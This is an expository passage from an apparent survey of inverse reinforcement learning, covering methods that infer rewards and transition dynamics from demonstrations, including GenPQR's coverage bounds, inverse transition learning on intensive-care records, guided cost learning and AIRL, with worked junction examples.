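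### Adding unlabelled trajectories

Often the learner has many trajectories of unknown quality, such as recordings of other drivers. *Semi-Supervised Apprenticeship Learning* (Valko, Ghavamzadeh and Lazaric, 2012) added such trajectories to Abbeel and Ng's approach by favouring rewards that separate clusters of trajectories. *Maximum Entropy Semi-Supervised Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Audiffren, Valko and colleagues, 2015) added them to maximum-entropy IRL by subtracting a penalty from the log-likelihood of the demonstrations. For each pair of trajectories, the penalty is the squared difference in total reward, multiplied by a measure of how similar the two trajectories are. The learner therefore prefers rewards that give similar trajectories similar totals.

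This method uses the unlabelled trajectories to learn about the reward, not the dynamics. Every round still solves the soft Bellman equations with a known model, although Audiffren and colleagues note that the learner could approximate this step from the recorded transitions. The quality of the extra data matters more than in relative entropy IRL, where random behaviour is enough. On a simulated highway with one demonstration and 20 unlabelled trajectories, the method beat ordinary maximum-entropy IRL when at least 15% of the unlabelled trajectories came from drivers with the expert's reward. When none did, it performed worse than ordinary maximum-entropy IRL, and adding more such trajectories lowered its performance further.

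### Classification, then regression

Van der Laan, Kallus and Bibaut (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions*, developed a method for soft-optimal experts, now called GenPQR, and proved how its error depends on the data. They start from the reward log π(a|s). Every other reward that fits the expert's behaviour differs from it by a potential, so the learner needs a rule that picks one potential. Van der Laan and colleagues fix the average reward in each state:

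Σ μ(a|s) r(s,a) = g(s), summing over actions a

The analyst chooses both the reference distribution μ and the number g(s). An anchor action is the special case where μ puts all its weight on one action. The algorithm then has three steps:

1. Train a classifier to predict the expert's action from the state, and take the logarithm of its probabilities. Call the result û(s,a).
2. Set Q̂ to zero everywhere. For each recorded transition from s to s′ under action a, compute the target û(s,a) − g(s) + γ Σ μ(a′|s′) Q̂(s′,a′), summing over actions a′. Fit a regression that predicts these targets from s and a, use it as the new Q̂, and repeat until Q̂ settles.
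3. Compute the reward as r̂(s,a) = Q̂(s,a) − Σ μ(a′|s) Q̂(s,a′) + g(s).

This Q̂ estimates the value of following μ when the reward is log π − g, so it differs from the expert's Q. The second step is therefore ordinary policy evaluation, which is easier than searching for a best policy.

For example, at the earlier junction A, the expert goes left 88% of the time. Let left be the anchor at A and the exit be the anchor at B, both with reward 0. Suppose the expert takes the exit on half of its visits to B, so the exit's Q̂ is log 0.5 = −0.69. Suppose also that half of the recorded right turns led to B and the other half ended the episode. The targets are log 0.12 − 0.9 × 0.69 = −2.74 for right turns that led to B and log 0.12 = −2.12 for the others. The regression fits their average, −2.43. Subtracting the anchor's Q̂, log 0.88 = −0.13, gives a reward of −2.30 for turning right. The inversion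 formula from the 1987 to 2010 work gives the same reward when the learner knows that p = 0.5.

Here the learner was never given p, but averaging the targets is equivalent to counting how often right led to B and using that frequency in the Bellman equation. When the regression keeps a separate value for each state and action, it gives the same answer as a model estimated by counting. It also has the same gap, because if nobody recorded a right turn, there are no targets to average. A regression that shares information across actions will still give an estimate for that turn, but the estimate is based on other turns and the assumption that they are similar.

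Regression has an advantage when states are continuous or very numerous, because the learner can predict one average value for each state and action instead of a whole distribution over next states. These methods need no model in the sense that nobody has to write down or store P(s′|s,a), but the data must still contain samples from it.

### How much coverage the method needs

Van der Laan and colleagues make this requirement precise with a bound on the error in the reward:

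‖r − r̂‖ ≤ √C_action × [ ‖Q − Q̂‖ + (1 + γ√C/(1 − γ)) × ‖log π − û‖ ]

The double bars denote root-mean-square size, averaged over the states and actions in the data distribution. On the left is the error in the normalised reward. On the right are the regression error, measured against the exact solution for the fitted classifier, and the error in the classifier's log-probabilities. C is the product of three coverage constants, each of which is at least 1 and must be finite:

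- **Action coverage (C_action)** is the largest ratio of μ(a|s) to π(a|s). It is large if the normalisation relies on actions that the expert rarely takes.
- **Long-run state coverage** compares how often each state would occur if an agent followed μ forever with how often it occurs in the data, and takes the largest ratio.
- **One-step state coverage** compares how often each state occurs one step after the data with how often it would occur if an agent followed μ forever, and again takes the largest ratio.

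The factor 1/(1 − γ) appears because an error in one state's log-probability affects the estimated value of every state that leads to that state. The factor is 10 at γ = 0.9 and 10,000 at the monthly discount factor of 0.9999 that Rust used to model Harold Zurcher's decisions.

Zurcher's buses also show how strict the state conditions are. If the anchor is replacing the engine, an agent that always followed it would replace every engine every month, so the buses would never leave the lowest few mileage intervals. The records contain many higher mileages, which makes the one-step constant infinite. Choosing "keep" as the anchor doesn't help, because every bus would then end up in the top interval. The method might still work on these records, since the conditions are sufficient but not necessary, but this bound wouldn't assure it.

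Action coverage is easier to satisfy, but it gets worse quickly as the anchor becomes rare. The table below sets γ to 0.9 and both state-coverage constants to 1, their best possible value. The bound then multiplies the regression error by √C_action and the classifier's error by √C_action + 9C_action.

| Chance that the expert takes the anchor | Expected anchor choices in 1,000 visits | C_action | Multiplier on regression error | Multiplier on classifier error |
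|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 2 | 1.4 | 19 |
| 25% | 250 | 4 | 2 | 38 |
| 5% | 50 | 20 | 4.5 | 184 |
| 1% | 10 | 100 | 10 | 910 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 1,000 | 32 | 9,032 |

At zero, C_action is infinite. These multipliers are worst-case limits, and typical errors can be far smaller. However, the classifier's error also tends to grow when actions are rare, because logarithms magnify small mistakes in small probabilities. Estimating 0.1% when the truth is 0.2% changes the logarithm by 0.69, while an error of the same size near 50% changes it by 0.002. In their experiments, van der Laan and colleagues limited this effect by keeping estimated probabilities at or above about 1%. For the driver's one-in-22,000 turn, that would replace a logarithm of −10 with about −4.6.

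An analyst can avoid a rare anchor by choosing a different μ, such as the expert's own policy, which makes C_action equal to 1. The analyst then has to know the average reward the expert earns in each state, which requires separate data on outcomes. Even then, the bound barely constrains the inferred reward for a rare action, because it weights errors by how often the expert takes each action. If the expert takes an action 1% of the time and its inferred reward is off by 1, that error alone adds only 0.1 to the root-mean-square error, and an error of any size adds nothing if the expert never takes the action.

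### What the simulations found

Van der Laan and colleagues tested GenPQR in a simulated environment with continuous states and γ = 0.9, and averaged the results over 100 runs. They mainly compared it with DeepPQR, which Sinong Geng and colleagues published in 2020. DeepPQR estimates the anchor's value only from transitions where the expert took the anchor, while GenPQR's regression uses all transitions.

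With 200 trajectories and the anchor making up 16% of choices, GenPQR's mean squared error in the reward was 0.91, against 2.60 for DeepPQR. With 2,500 trajectories and the anchor at 25%, the errors were closer, at 0.60 for GenPQR and 0.70 for DeepPQR. Van der Laan and colleagues then kept 2,500 trajectories and raised the number of actions from 5 to 40, which cut the number of anchor choices from about 6,400 to 800. DeepPQR's error rose above 4, while GenPQR's stayed below 0.5. Sharing information across actions therefore helped greatly in this environment.

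The choice of regression also affected the recovered reward. In a test with 1,000 trajectories, two versions of GenPQR used the same kind of classifier and predicted held-out actions equally well, but the reward had an error of 0.37 with neural-network regression and 1.07 with boosted decision trees. A user who could check only how well the method predicts behaviour could not have told which reward was better.

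Another experiment had 20 actions and used the expert's own policy as μ. A separate sample of states and outcomes, without actions, supplied the average rewards. With 100 extra trajectories, the method did about as well as it did with an anchor. With 5,000 extra trajectories, the error fell from 0.443 to 0.210, and it was nearly as low, at 0.227, when all 20 actions counted equally. Given the exact policy and average rewards, the error was 0.097, so more than half of the remaining error came from estimating those two inputs.

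The conditions in all of these simulations suited the method. The expert was soft-optimal by construction, the transitions were almost entirely deterministic, and the test states came from the same process as the training states. Trajectories that left the permitted region restarted at a random point inside it, which spread the data across the state space. Even with 40 actions, the expert chose the anchor action about 800 times in 25,000 steps, so the experiments did not test an anchor action that the expert almost never chooses.

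## Estimating the reward and the dynamics together (from 2013)

Regression methods learn where an action leads only from recordings of somebody taking it. But an expert's choices are also evidence about the actions they rejected. If a driver wants to get home and always turns left at a junction, turning right probably takes longer. From 2013, researchers used this evidence to estimate the dynamics, including transitions nobody had recorded.

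Consider again the junction A, where the expert goes left 88% of the time and a right turn leads to B with probability p. The expert's choices satisfy

r(A,left) − r(A,right) = 1.99 + 0.9 p V(B)

Suppose we know that both turns have the same immediate reward and that V(B) is −10. The left side is then 0, so p is 1.99/9, or about 0.22. We have estimated a transition probability without any recording of what happens after a right turn. But one equation can determine only one unknown, so this works only because we knew the rewards.

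### When the goal is known

In *Learning an Internal Dynamics Model from Control Demonstration*, Golub, Chase and Yu (2013) studied a nonhuman primate controlling a brain–machine interface, a device that turns recorded brain activity into movement. The researchers had set the task, so they knew the animal's goal, but they didn't know its internal model, meaning what it expected its own neural commands to do. Visual feedback arrives late, so the animal needs such a model to predict the current state of the device. Golub and colleagues estimated the internal model, the predictions and the feedback delay together. The internal model differed from the real dynamics and explained the animal's commands significantly better.

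In a follow-up, *Internal models for interpreting neural population activity during sensorimotor control*, Golub, Yu and Chase (2015) measured how much this difference mattered in two rhesus monkeys. The monkeys used neural commands to move a cursor to targets, and saw the results 100 to 133 milliseconds late. The researchers had programmed the interface, so they knew exactly how each command moved the cursor. They assumed that a monkey aims straight at the target from wherever it thinks the cursor is, and looked for the internal model that best fitted this assumption. The mismatch between the internal models and the real interface explained roughly 65% of the movement errors. Much of the apparent imprecision therefore came from aiming accurately with a wrong model of the dynamics. An observer who had to guess the target and assumed that the monkey understood the interface would often have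 guessed wrong.

### Three unknowns and one likelihood

Usually the reward is unknown too. Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016) took on this harder problem in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*. They distinguish three unknowns, each with its own parameters:

- the expert's reward, with parameters θ_R
- the real dynamics, with parameters θ_T
- the expert's belief about the dynamics, with parameters θ_B

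The learner looks for the parameters that make the demonstrations most probable. Apart from a term for the starting states, which doesn't depend on any of the parameters, the log-likelihood is

Σ [ log π(a|s; θ_R, θ_B) + log P(s′|s,a; θ_T) ], summing over all recorded steps.

The policy term measures how well the parameters explain the expert's choices. It depends on the dynamics the expert believes in, because the expert uses them to plan. The transition term measures how well the parameters explain what happened after each choice, which depends only on the real dynamics.

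The two terms share no parameters, so in this general form the expert's choices provide no information about the real dynamics. They become informative only if we assume some relation between the expert's belief and the real dynamics. In their experiment, Herman and colleagues assume that the belief is correct, which makes θ_B and θ_T the same, so one set of dynamics has to fit both the choices and their outcomes.

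To improve the parameters, the learner needs to know how a small change in each one affects the policy. Write ∂ for the derivative with respect to one parameter. For a soft-optimal expert,

∂ log π(a|s) = ∂Q(s,a) − Σ π(a′|s) ∂Q(s,a′), summing over actions a′.

A change therefore makes the recorded action more probable if it raises that action's Q-value by more than the average. The change in Q comes from three sources:

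∂Q(s,a) = ∂r(s,a) + γ Σ ∂P(s′|s,a) V(s′) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) Σ π(a′|s′) ∂Q(s′,a′)

The first term is the change in the immediate reward. The second is the effect of changes in the probabilities of next states, weighted by those states' values. The third passes on changes in Q from the next state, and through it from states further away. Since ∂Q appears on both sides of the equation, Herman and colleagues start from any guess and apply the equation repeatedly. They prove that this converges to the only solution, as the same procedure does for the Bellman equations.

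When V(B) is −10 and the two turns at junction A have equal rewards, raising p makes turning right less attractive. Each recorded left turn therefore raises the estimate of p, and each right turn lowers it by more, because right turns are rarer. With 88 left turns and 12 right turns, the two effects balance at p = 0.22.

The algorithm begins with random reward weights and a first estimate of the dynamics from counting recorded transitions. It then repeats three steps until the parameters settle:

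1. Solve the soft Bellman equations for the current reward and dynamics, which gives Q, V and the policy.
2. Solve the gradient equation for ∂Q.
3. Add up the derivatives of both likelihood terms over the demonstrations, and move every parameter a small step in the direction that raises the total.

Like maximum-entropy IRL, the method has to plan across the whole state space in every round, which Herman and colleagues acknowledge as a disadvantage.

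### Learning about forests from people who avoid them

Herman and colleagues tested the method on a simulated navigation task. They divided a satellite image into a grid of cells, each either forest or open ground. The expert could move in four directions or stay put. On open ground, a move succeeded with probability 0.8 and otherwise slipped to the left or right of the intended direction. In the forest, it succeeded with probability 0.3 and otherwise had a random outcome. The expert received one reward for being in bright cells, which favoured roads, and another for being at the goal. The expert therefore had to choose between short routes through the forest and longer, more reliable ones around it.

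The learner knew which cells were forest but not how movement worked there. It had to estimate nine distributions, one for each of the four directions on each kind of ground and one for staying put. Each distribution had five possible outcomes, so there were 45 transition parameters (36 of them free, because each distribution's probabilities sum to 1), compared with only two unknown reward weights.

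Herman and colleagues compared the joint method with causal-entropy IRL and relative entropy IRL, both using dynamics estimated by counting. The joint method gave a higher probability to new demonstrations from the true expert, and this difference was statistically significant with more than three demonstrations. Its estimates of the dynamics and the policy were also closer to the truth. They then moved the learned rewards and dynamics to a second satellite image, where the joint method again did better, with a significant difference at least when it had more than 12 demonstrations.

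The comparison put relative entropy IRL at a disadvantage. The method normally learns from real trajectories produced by someone other than the expert, but none were available, so Herman and colleagues simulated some using the estimated dynamics and an estimate of the expert's own policy. The result is therefore weak evidence of how the method performs with the data it was designed for. Causal-entropy IRL is the fairer comparison because it differs from the joint method mainly in keeping its first estimate of the dynamics fixed.

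Much of the improvement depends on the assumption that all forest cells share the same reward and dynamics. A few steps in one part of the forest, or each decision to walk around it, then provide information about the whole forest. On a grid of 400 cells with five actions, the expert's policy would contain 1,600 free choice probabilities, which the model has to fit with 38 free parameters. If each cell had its own reward and dynamics, the model would have 2,000 unknown rewards and 2,000 unknown transition distributions. It could then fit a detour by changing the dynamics of a single cell, and the detour would provide no information about the rest of the forest.

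Herman and colleagues also computed the expert's policy from the true dynamics, so the expert's beliefs in the experiment were guaranteed to be correct. A real walker might avoid a forest because they overestimate how hard it is to cross.

### Dislike or doubt

An expert who avoids a route may dislike it or expect it to fail. Suppose our driver can reach a destination worth 10 by the main road, which is always open, or over the lifting bridge. If the bridge is closed, she ends up in a state worth 0. Let γ be 0.9 and the immediate reward be 0 for the main road and r for the bridge. If she believes the bridge is open with probability b, the Q-values are 9 for the main road and r + 9b for the bridge.

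She takes the bridge on 12% of her trips, so its Q-value must be 1.99 below that of the main road. At least two explanations fit perfectly:

- **Dislike:** r = −1.99 and b = 1. She expects the bridge to be open but doesn't like crossing it.
- **Doubt:** r = 0 and b = 0.78. She has nothing against the bridge but expects to find it closed 22% of the time.

Any other belief b also fits if r = 7.01 − 9b. Recording more of her choices doesn't help, because all of these pairs predict that she will take the bridge 12% of the time. Their predictions differ once her beliefs change. If the city puts up a reliable sign showing that the bridge is open, a driver who dislikes the bridge will still cross on 12% of trips, while one who only doubted that it was open will cross on half of them.

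If we assume her belief is correct, we can choose one of these pairs, but it could be the wrong one. If the bridge is always open and she only doubts that it is, the learner will infer that she dislikes it, and a car trained on the inferred reward will avoid the bridge for no reason. We also need data on how often the bridge is open. If nobody has recorded a crossing of this bridge or a similar one, b and r remain undetermined even if her belief is correct.

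We could tell the two explanations apart by observing her when the destination is worth more. If it is worth 20, a driver who dislikes the bridge still crosses it 12% of the time, because the dislike lowers her reward by the same amount as before. A driver who doubts the bridge crosses it less than 2% of the time, because she now loses twice as much if it is closed. But we can use this difference only if we know what the destinations are worth to her.

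### Learning mistaken beliefs from known tasks

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) used this kind of variation in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*. They first estimate what a person believes about the dynamics by observing the person on training tasks with known rewards. They then use these beliefs to infer what the person wants on new tasks. They assume that the beliefs stay the same throughout, and that the learner knows the real dynamics or can estimate them separately.

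Their method fits one Q-function for each training task and one set of believed dynamics that all the tasks share. It maximises the probability of the person's actions while penalising violations of the soft Bellman equations. In continuous environments, it can't check the equations in every state, so it checks them at states that a random policy visited in the real environment. This means the method still needs some access to states that the person might not reach.

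With only one training task, the method can fit almost any behaviour by attributing to the person a belief that every action leads straight to the goal. Training on several goals rules this out, since the same action can't lead to all of them. Reddy and colleagues also tried limiting the outcomes a person can expect from an action to those that some action could really produce from the same state. The person could then believe that the left button moves them down, but not across the whole map.

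They tested this on a 7-by-7 grid where a simulated user had mixed up the four direction buttons. There were 49 tasks, each with a different cell as the goal, and the estimated beliefs became more accurate with more training tasks. Causal-entropy IRL failed to recover the user's reward when it assumed the user knew the real dynamics, but succeeded when it used the estimated beliefs. A variant of Herman and colleagues' method, which inferred the reward and the mistaken beliefs at the same time, did better than chance but much worse than the two-stage approach. Reddy and colleagues note that their method could in principle also work when the rewards are unknown, but that the user's beliefs are then usually too hard to learn correctly.

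They also tested the approach on 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player must land a spacecraft between two flags. The players often crashed, and their actions would have made more sense if the game's physics had been slower. The researchers then built an assistant that estimated where each player expected an action to take the craft, and chose the action that would really take it there. With this help, the players succeeded significantly more often and crashed less. On a seven-point scale, their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

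This is good evidence that the assistant helps, but weaker evidence that the players had mistaken beliefs. The assistant reduced the craft's average speed by 30%, which could make the game easier whatever the players believed. Reddy and colleagues also point out that people may know the real dynamics but plan with a simpler version because the full calculation is too demanding. The method would estimate the simpler version whether players believed it or only planned with it. That may be enough to predict behaviour in the same game, but correcting a false belief could have a different effect from giving someone more time to think.

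### Treating avoided actions as evidence

Inverse Transition Learning (ITL) also assumes a known reward, but tries to learn the real dynamics from an expert who already understands them reasonably well. It mainly uses the narrow coverage of expert data as evidence about the dynamics. If a good expert never takes an action in a familiar state, that action probably has worse consequences than the ones the expert does take.

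*Bayesian Inverse Transition Learning for Offline Settings* (Benac, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2023) introduced the first version of inverse transition learning (ITL), which required both the reward and the expert's complete policy. In a simulated problem with 15 states and a perfectly optimal expert, planning with estimated dynamics found the best action in 67% of states when the estimate used 15 episodes, and in 83% when it used 300. ITL found the best action in every state with either amount of data. That result was guaranteed, because the method was given the expert's best action in every state and rejected any dynamics under which a different action would be best.

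Benac, Sharma and colleagues (2026) removed the need for a complete policy in *Bayesian Inverse Transition Learning*. They assume that the expert takes every action whose Q-value is close enough to the best, within a tolerance ε, and never takes any other action. In each recorded state, the estimated dynamics must satisfy two constraints:

Q(s,a) − Q(s,a′) ≥ ε, if the expert took a but not a′

|Q(s,a) − Q(s,a″)| ≤ ε, if the expert took both a and a″

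Suppose ε is 1 and the expert's action has a Q-value of 4. An untried action has no immediate reward and leads either to a state worth 10, with probability q, or to a state worth 0. With γ at 0.95, its Q-value is 9.5q. The constraint requires this to be at most 4 − ε = 3, so q is at most 0.32. Without the constraint, the usual estimate of q for an action with no data would be 0.5. If the expert's action had a Q-value of 8, the limit on q would be 0.74, and the constraint would not change the estimate.

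To find a single estimate, ITL starts with the counted frequencies and makes the smallest changes that satisfy the constraints. This is hard to do directly because the values of future states also depend on the dynamics. ITL therefore holds those values fixed, solves the easier problem, recalculates the values and adds new constraints, repeating these steps until the dynamics satisfy the original constraints. It weights each change by the number of recordings of the action. An untried action has none, so all its possible outcomes that satisfy the constraints count as equally good.

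A Bayesian version instead draws many possible dynamics that satisfy the constraints, which shows how much uncertainty remains. Benac and colleagues use a sampler that bounces off the boundaries of the permitted region and discards only 20 to 60% of its draws. Sampling from the unconstrained distribution would mean discarding nearly every draw.

An action can also be missing from the data by chance. If the expert takes a good action 12% of the time, it has a 53% chance of not appearing in five visits to the state. ITL would then require that action to be worse than the recorded ones. The synthetic tests mostly avoided this problem because Benac and colleagues selected a set of states and sampled 5 or 10 transitions for every near-optimal action in each of them, according to their appendix.

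They tested the methods on a 25-state gridworld and ten random 15-state environments. One comparison method adapts Herman and colleagues' approach to the case where the reward is known. The table shows the average share of states in which the planned action was near-optimal under the true dynamics, before and after the reward changed.

| Method | Gridworld | Gridworld, new reward | Random environments | Random environments, new reward |
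|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting transitions | 37% | 39% | 43% | 46% |
| Soft-optimal expert, known reward | 65% | 50% | 54% | 46% |
| ITL, single estimate | 65% | 51% | 76% | 50% |
| ITL, Bayesian | 78% | 64% | 75% | 38% |

On the original tasks, ITL chose good actions far more often than counting did, but its single estimate reduced the total error in the transition probabilities by only about 3% in the gridworld and 8% in the random environments. Each constraint limits the average value of what follows an avoided action, but doesn't identify the state the action leads to. An action that leads to a bad state half the time and one that always leads to a mediocre state can satisfy the same constraint.

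This matters when the reward changes. In the random environments, the new reward reversed the ranking of the states, so actions that the expert had avoided could become the best. The expert's old choices had shown that these actions were unattractive, but not which states they led to. Most of ITL's advantage disappeared, and the Bayesian version did worse than counting. The results were better in the gridworld, where the new reward moved some obstacles but not the goal.

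### What clinicians' choices imply about treatments

Benac and colleagues also applied ITL to intensive-care patients with hypotension, or dangerously low blood pressure. Their sample came from MIMIC-IV, a public database of anonymised records from a hospital in Boston, and had 1,684 admissions and about 100,000 recorded transitions. They grouped the patients' measurements of blood oxygen, blood pressure, consciousness and creatinine, which indicates kidney function, into 36 states. The four actions were giving intravenous fluids, drugs that raise blood pressure, both, or neither.

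The researchers specified the reward themselves. It starts at 60 and loses 10 points for each step that oxygen, blood pressure or creatinine worsens. They argue that clinicians can more easily say which outcomes are good than describe how a body responds to treatment. They counted a treatment as near-optimal in a given state if clinicians had used it in at least 5% of the recorded cases, which makes the method less sensitive to rare or mistaken choices.

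Both versions of ITL selected one of these common treatments in 100% of states, compared with 52% for planning with the counted dynamics and 56% for the adaptation of Herman and colleagues' method. They also matched the clinicians' most common treatment in about half of the states, compared with a third for the other two methods. After Benac and colleagues removed oxygen from the reward, the single estimate selected a common treatment in 97% of states and the Bayesian version in 90%, compared with 58% for counting.

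The 100% means only that the algorithm satisfied its constraints, which require the clinicians' common choices to look best. The estimated effects of the treatments could still be inaccurate, and following the plan might not help patients. The scores for the changed reward are also hard to interpret, because Benac and colleagues don't explain how they decided which treatments were near-optimal under it, and the records don't show what clinicians would have done with different goals.

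The estimates for untried treatments show what ITL adds. In one state where clinicians never gave fluids alone, counting gives every next state the same probability. The adaptation of Herman and colleagues' method puts all the probability on a single next state, which Benac and colleagues consider medically unrealistic. ITL's estimate is close to uniform but makes some outcomes slightly more likely than others, which seems reasonable given such indirect evidence.

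Even this small adjustment could be wrong if the reward or the states leave out something that matters to clinicians. Suppose clinicians withhold fluids because many of these patients have weak hearts, which none of the four measurements records. ITL can explain the choice only through outcomes it represents, so it may estimate that fluids worsen blood pressure or creatinine. A wrong assumption about the reward then distorts the dynamics, the reverse of the bridge example, where a wrong assumption about beliefs distorted the reward.

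An appendix describes a version of ITL that learns the reward too. In 20 gridworld datasets, it performed almost as well as the version given the true reward, with both choosing near-optimal actions in 73% of states. But it started from a reward of 10 at the goal and 0 everywhere else, and was penalised for departing from those values. The true reward also gave 10 for reaching the goal, with a small penalty for each step and a separate penalty for crossing certain cells. ITL therefore started with the most important part of the true reward, so the test doesn't show that it can infer an unfamiliar goal.

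### Using the laws of motion

For machines, physics can provide some of the missing structure. Self, Mahmud and colleagues (2020), in *Online inverse reinforcement learning with limited data*, consider a system whose equations of motion are known except for some constants, such as a mass or a friction coefficient. A few varied recordings can be enough to estimate these constants, and the equations then predict the motion in states the machine never visited.

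The learner also needs the actions the expert would take in those states. These are hard to determine because a good controller quickly brings the machine to its target and keeps it there, so later recordings contain very little new information. Self and colleagues fit a model of the expert's controller to the recordings, use it to predict actions in other states, and treat the predictions as additional demonstrations. With the motion equations and a set of known features, they can then estimate the weights of the reward and the value function by least squares. Multiplying the whole reward by a positive number doesn't change the best behaviour, so they have to fix one of the weights in advance.

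The artificial demonstrations contain no new observations of the expert, so they help the learner only if the fitted controller correctly predicts what the expert would do in states where nobody saw the expert act. Self and colleagues prove that the error in the controller's weights stays bounded if the recordings are varied enough and the chosen features can represent the controller well. An engineer may be able to choose such features for a drone that obeys familiar equations, but it is harder to know which features would predict a driver's choices in a part of the city she has never visited.

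In 2023, Chengyang Huang and colleagues proposed FP-IRL, which makes the more general physical assumption that the expert's movements resemble those of particles that drift and randomly spread, as described by the Fokker–Planck equation. It uses the observed trajectories to estimate a potential, the function whose slope determines the drift, and then derives both the reward and the transition probabilities from that potential. The link between the potential and the reward is a conjecture, so if an expert's behaviour doesn't follow it, FP-IRL could fit the observed movement well and still infer the wrong reward.

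## Letting the learner gather its own data (from 2016)

A learner with access to the environment, or to a simulator, can take an untried action and record what happens instead of assuming where it leads. From 2016, researchers built this data collection into the inference, so that each guess at the reward determined what data the learner gathered next.

Relative entropy IRL could learn nothing from our driver's avoidance of the ring road if no taxi trip in its fixed sample used that road either. A learner that can drive will take the ring road as soon as its current reward makes it attractive. Comparing the learner's trips with the driver's will then lower the reward for the ring road.

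### Act, compare, adjust

Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, applied this idea to robots. They infer a cost c, which is a reward with the sign reversed, and assume that the expert produces a trajectory τ with probability proportional to exp(−c(τ)). Their method looks for the cost that minimises

(average of c(τ) over the demonstrations) + log (average of exp(−c(τ))/q(τ) over the learner's own trajectories)

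where q(τ) is the probability that the learner's controller would produce τ. The first term lowers the cost of what the expert did, and the second raises the cost of what the learner did. Cheap trajectories dominate the second average, so the estimate is poor if the learner rarely produces them. Which trajectories are cheap changes whenever the cost changes, so no fixed sample stays good for long. Guided cost learning therefore repeats three steps:

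1. Run the current controller on the robot and add the resulting trajectories to the sample.
2. Adjust the cost, here a neural network, to reduce the sum above.
3. Improve the controller a little under the new cost.

The third step fits linear dynamics to the latest trajectories. This gives the learner a model of only the region it has just visited.

Finn and colleagues tested guided cost learning on a PR2, a two-armed research robot, using 25 to 30 demonstrations per task that people recorded by moving its arm. The method placed a dish in a rack in every trial, while relative entropy IRL never succeeded with a similar number of samples. With a cost that the researchers wrote by hand, the robot used so much force that it cracked a plate. In a harder task, pouring almonds into a cup, guided cost learning succeeded 84.7% of the time and relative entropy IRL 10%.

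The 84.7% came from running the whole loop again for each new position of the cup. When Finn and colleagues kept the learned cost function and only trained a new controller, the robot succeeded 34% of the time. They conclude that for complex skills the learned cost function explains the demonstrations only locally, and suggest keeping the controller and discarding the cost function. That works for pouring almonds, but most of the reasons for inferring a reward require keeping the cost function.

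### Rewards that survive a change of environment

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, wanted a reward that the learner could reuse. Their method, AIRL, compares single steps, because weights for whole trajectories make the estimates very noisy. It trains a classifier, the discriminator, to estimate the probability that a step came from the expert:

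D(s,a) = exp f(s,a) / (exp f(s,a) + π(a|s))

Here π is the learner's current policy and f is the function to be learned. The learner then improves its policy using the reward log D − log(1 − D), which equals f − log π.

Suppose the expert goes left at junction A 88% of the time, the learner goes left half the time, and both reach A equally often. The best discriminator assigns a probability of 0.88/(0.88 + 0.5) = 0.64 that a left turn came from the expert, and 0.19 that a right turn did. The learner's rewards are then 0.57 for left and −1.43 for right, so it turns left more often. Once it also goes left 88% of the time, the discriminator can only guess, and both rewards are 0.

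At that point f(s,a) equals log π(a|s) for the expert's policy, which is the uninformative reward that only restates behaviour. To get something more useful, Fu and colleagues split f into two parts:

f(s,a,s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The function h captures the shaping, and g is the reward to keep. Shaping usually makes a reward depend on the action, because different actions lead to states with different potentials. A g that depends only on the state can therefore represent almost none of it. Fu and colleagues prove that if the true reward also depends only on the state, the dynamics are deterministic, and the states are sufficiently connected, then g equals the true reward and h equals the expert's value function, each up to a constant.

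The researchers tested AIRL's learned rewards by changing the environment after training. A simulated four-legged "ant" first learned to run forwards, and then they shrank and disabled its two front legs. A new policy trained on AIRL's reward turned the body around and crawled with the hind legs, scoring 130, compared with 316 for a policy trained on the true reward. A policy copied from the original ant scored −59 and didn't move forwards. In a maze whose wall had moved, only AIRL with a state-only reward reached the goal consistently.

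Restricting the reward to depend only on the state can also hurt performance. On a standard running benchmark with no change of environment, the state-only version scored 892, while a version whose reward could also depend on the action scored 1,839.

### What the learner still cannot see

Of the three gaps in the driver's data, the learner can fill the ones about transitions by acting in the environment, at least in places it can reach. But guided cost learning and AIRL collect no new observations of the driver, so her choices at the 960 unseen junctions remain unknown.

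Every recorded step at such a junction came from the learner, so the discriminator does best by giving the expert a probability of 0, and f falls without limit unless the training procedure restrains it. The method therefore treats a place missing from her recorded trips as a place to avoid. This is partly justified if the learner starts its trips where she starts hers, because she could have gone there and didn't. But the recordings may have missed a place she visits only occasionally, such as the garden centre. And if a diversion forced her to the far side of the city, the discriminator would have no examples of which turns she would prefer there. The learner could only extrapolate g from familiar junctions, relying on whatever they have in common with the new ones.

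### When outcomes are random

AIRL's proof assumes deterministic dynamics because the formula for f uses only the next state that actually occurred. Suppose a right turn at A leads to B, worth 10, half the time and otherwise ends the episode with value 0. If h measures value and γ is 0.9, the term γh(s′) is 9 after some right turns and 0 after others. But the expert and the learner face the same dynamics, so the outcome of a right turn doesn't indicate which of them made it, and the ideal discriminator's output doesn't depend on it. AIRL can fit that discriminator only by making h equal at both outcomes, and then h no longer measures value.

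Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Encoding Dynamic Information in Reward Shaping*, trace the problem back to the first version of maximum-entropy IRL, which favours lucky trajectories. One remedy is to sample so much that every outcome appears in the right proportion, which is expensive. They instead estimate the transition probabilities and replace the single outcome with an average:

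f(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ P̂(s′|s,a) h(s′) − h(s), summing over next states s′

In the example, the middle term becomes 4.5 for every right turn, whatever happened afterwards. Zhan and colleagues refit the model P̂ as the learner acts. They also use it to generate short artificial trajectories. Because the model is unreliable early on, they increase the share of these trajectories as training proceeds.

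With the true probabilities, this is ordinary potential-based shaping and leaves the best policy unchanged. An inaccurate model adds an error that doesn't cancel. If P̂ puts the chance of reaching B at 0.6, the shaped reward for every right turn is 0.9 too high. Zhan and colleagues prove that the resulting loss in performance shrinks to zero as the model's error does. In simulated locomotion tasks, their method outperformed earlier ones when the dynamics were random and roughly matched them when the dynamics were deterministic. It also needed considerably fewer interactions.

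### When the practice environment is wrong

Often the learner can't practise where the expert acted. It may have a simulator, or a car with different brakes. Viano, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, studied how much this costs a learner that uses causal-entropy IRL. The learner receives the frequencies with which the expert visits each state, and looks for a policy that produces the same frequencies under its own dynamics. Compared with learning from an expert who shares its dynamics, the loss in value is at most

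γ R_max d / (1 − γ)²

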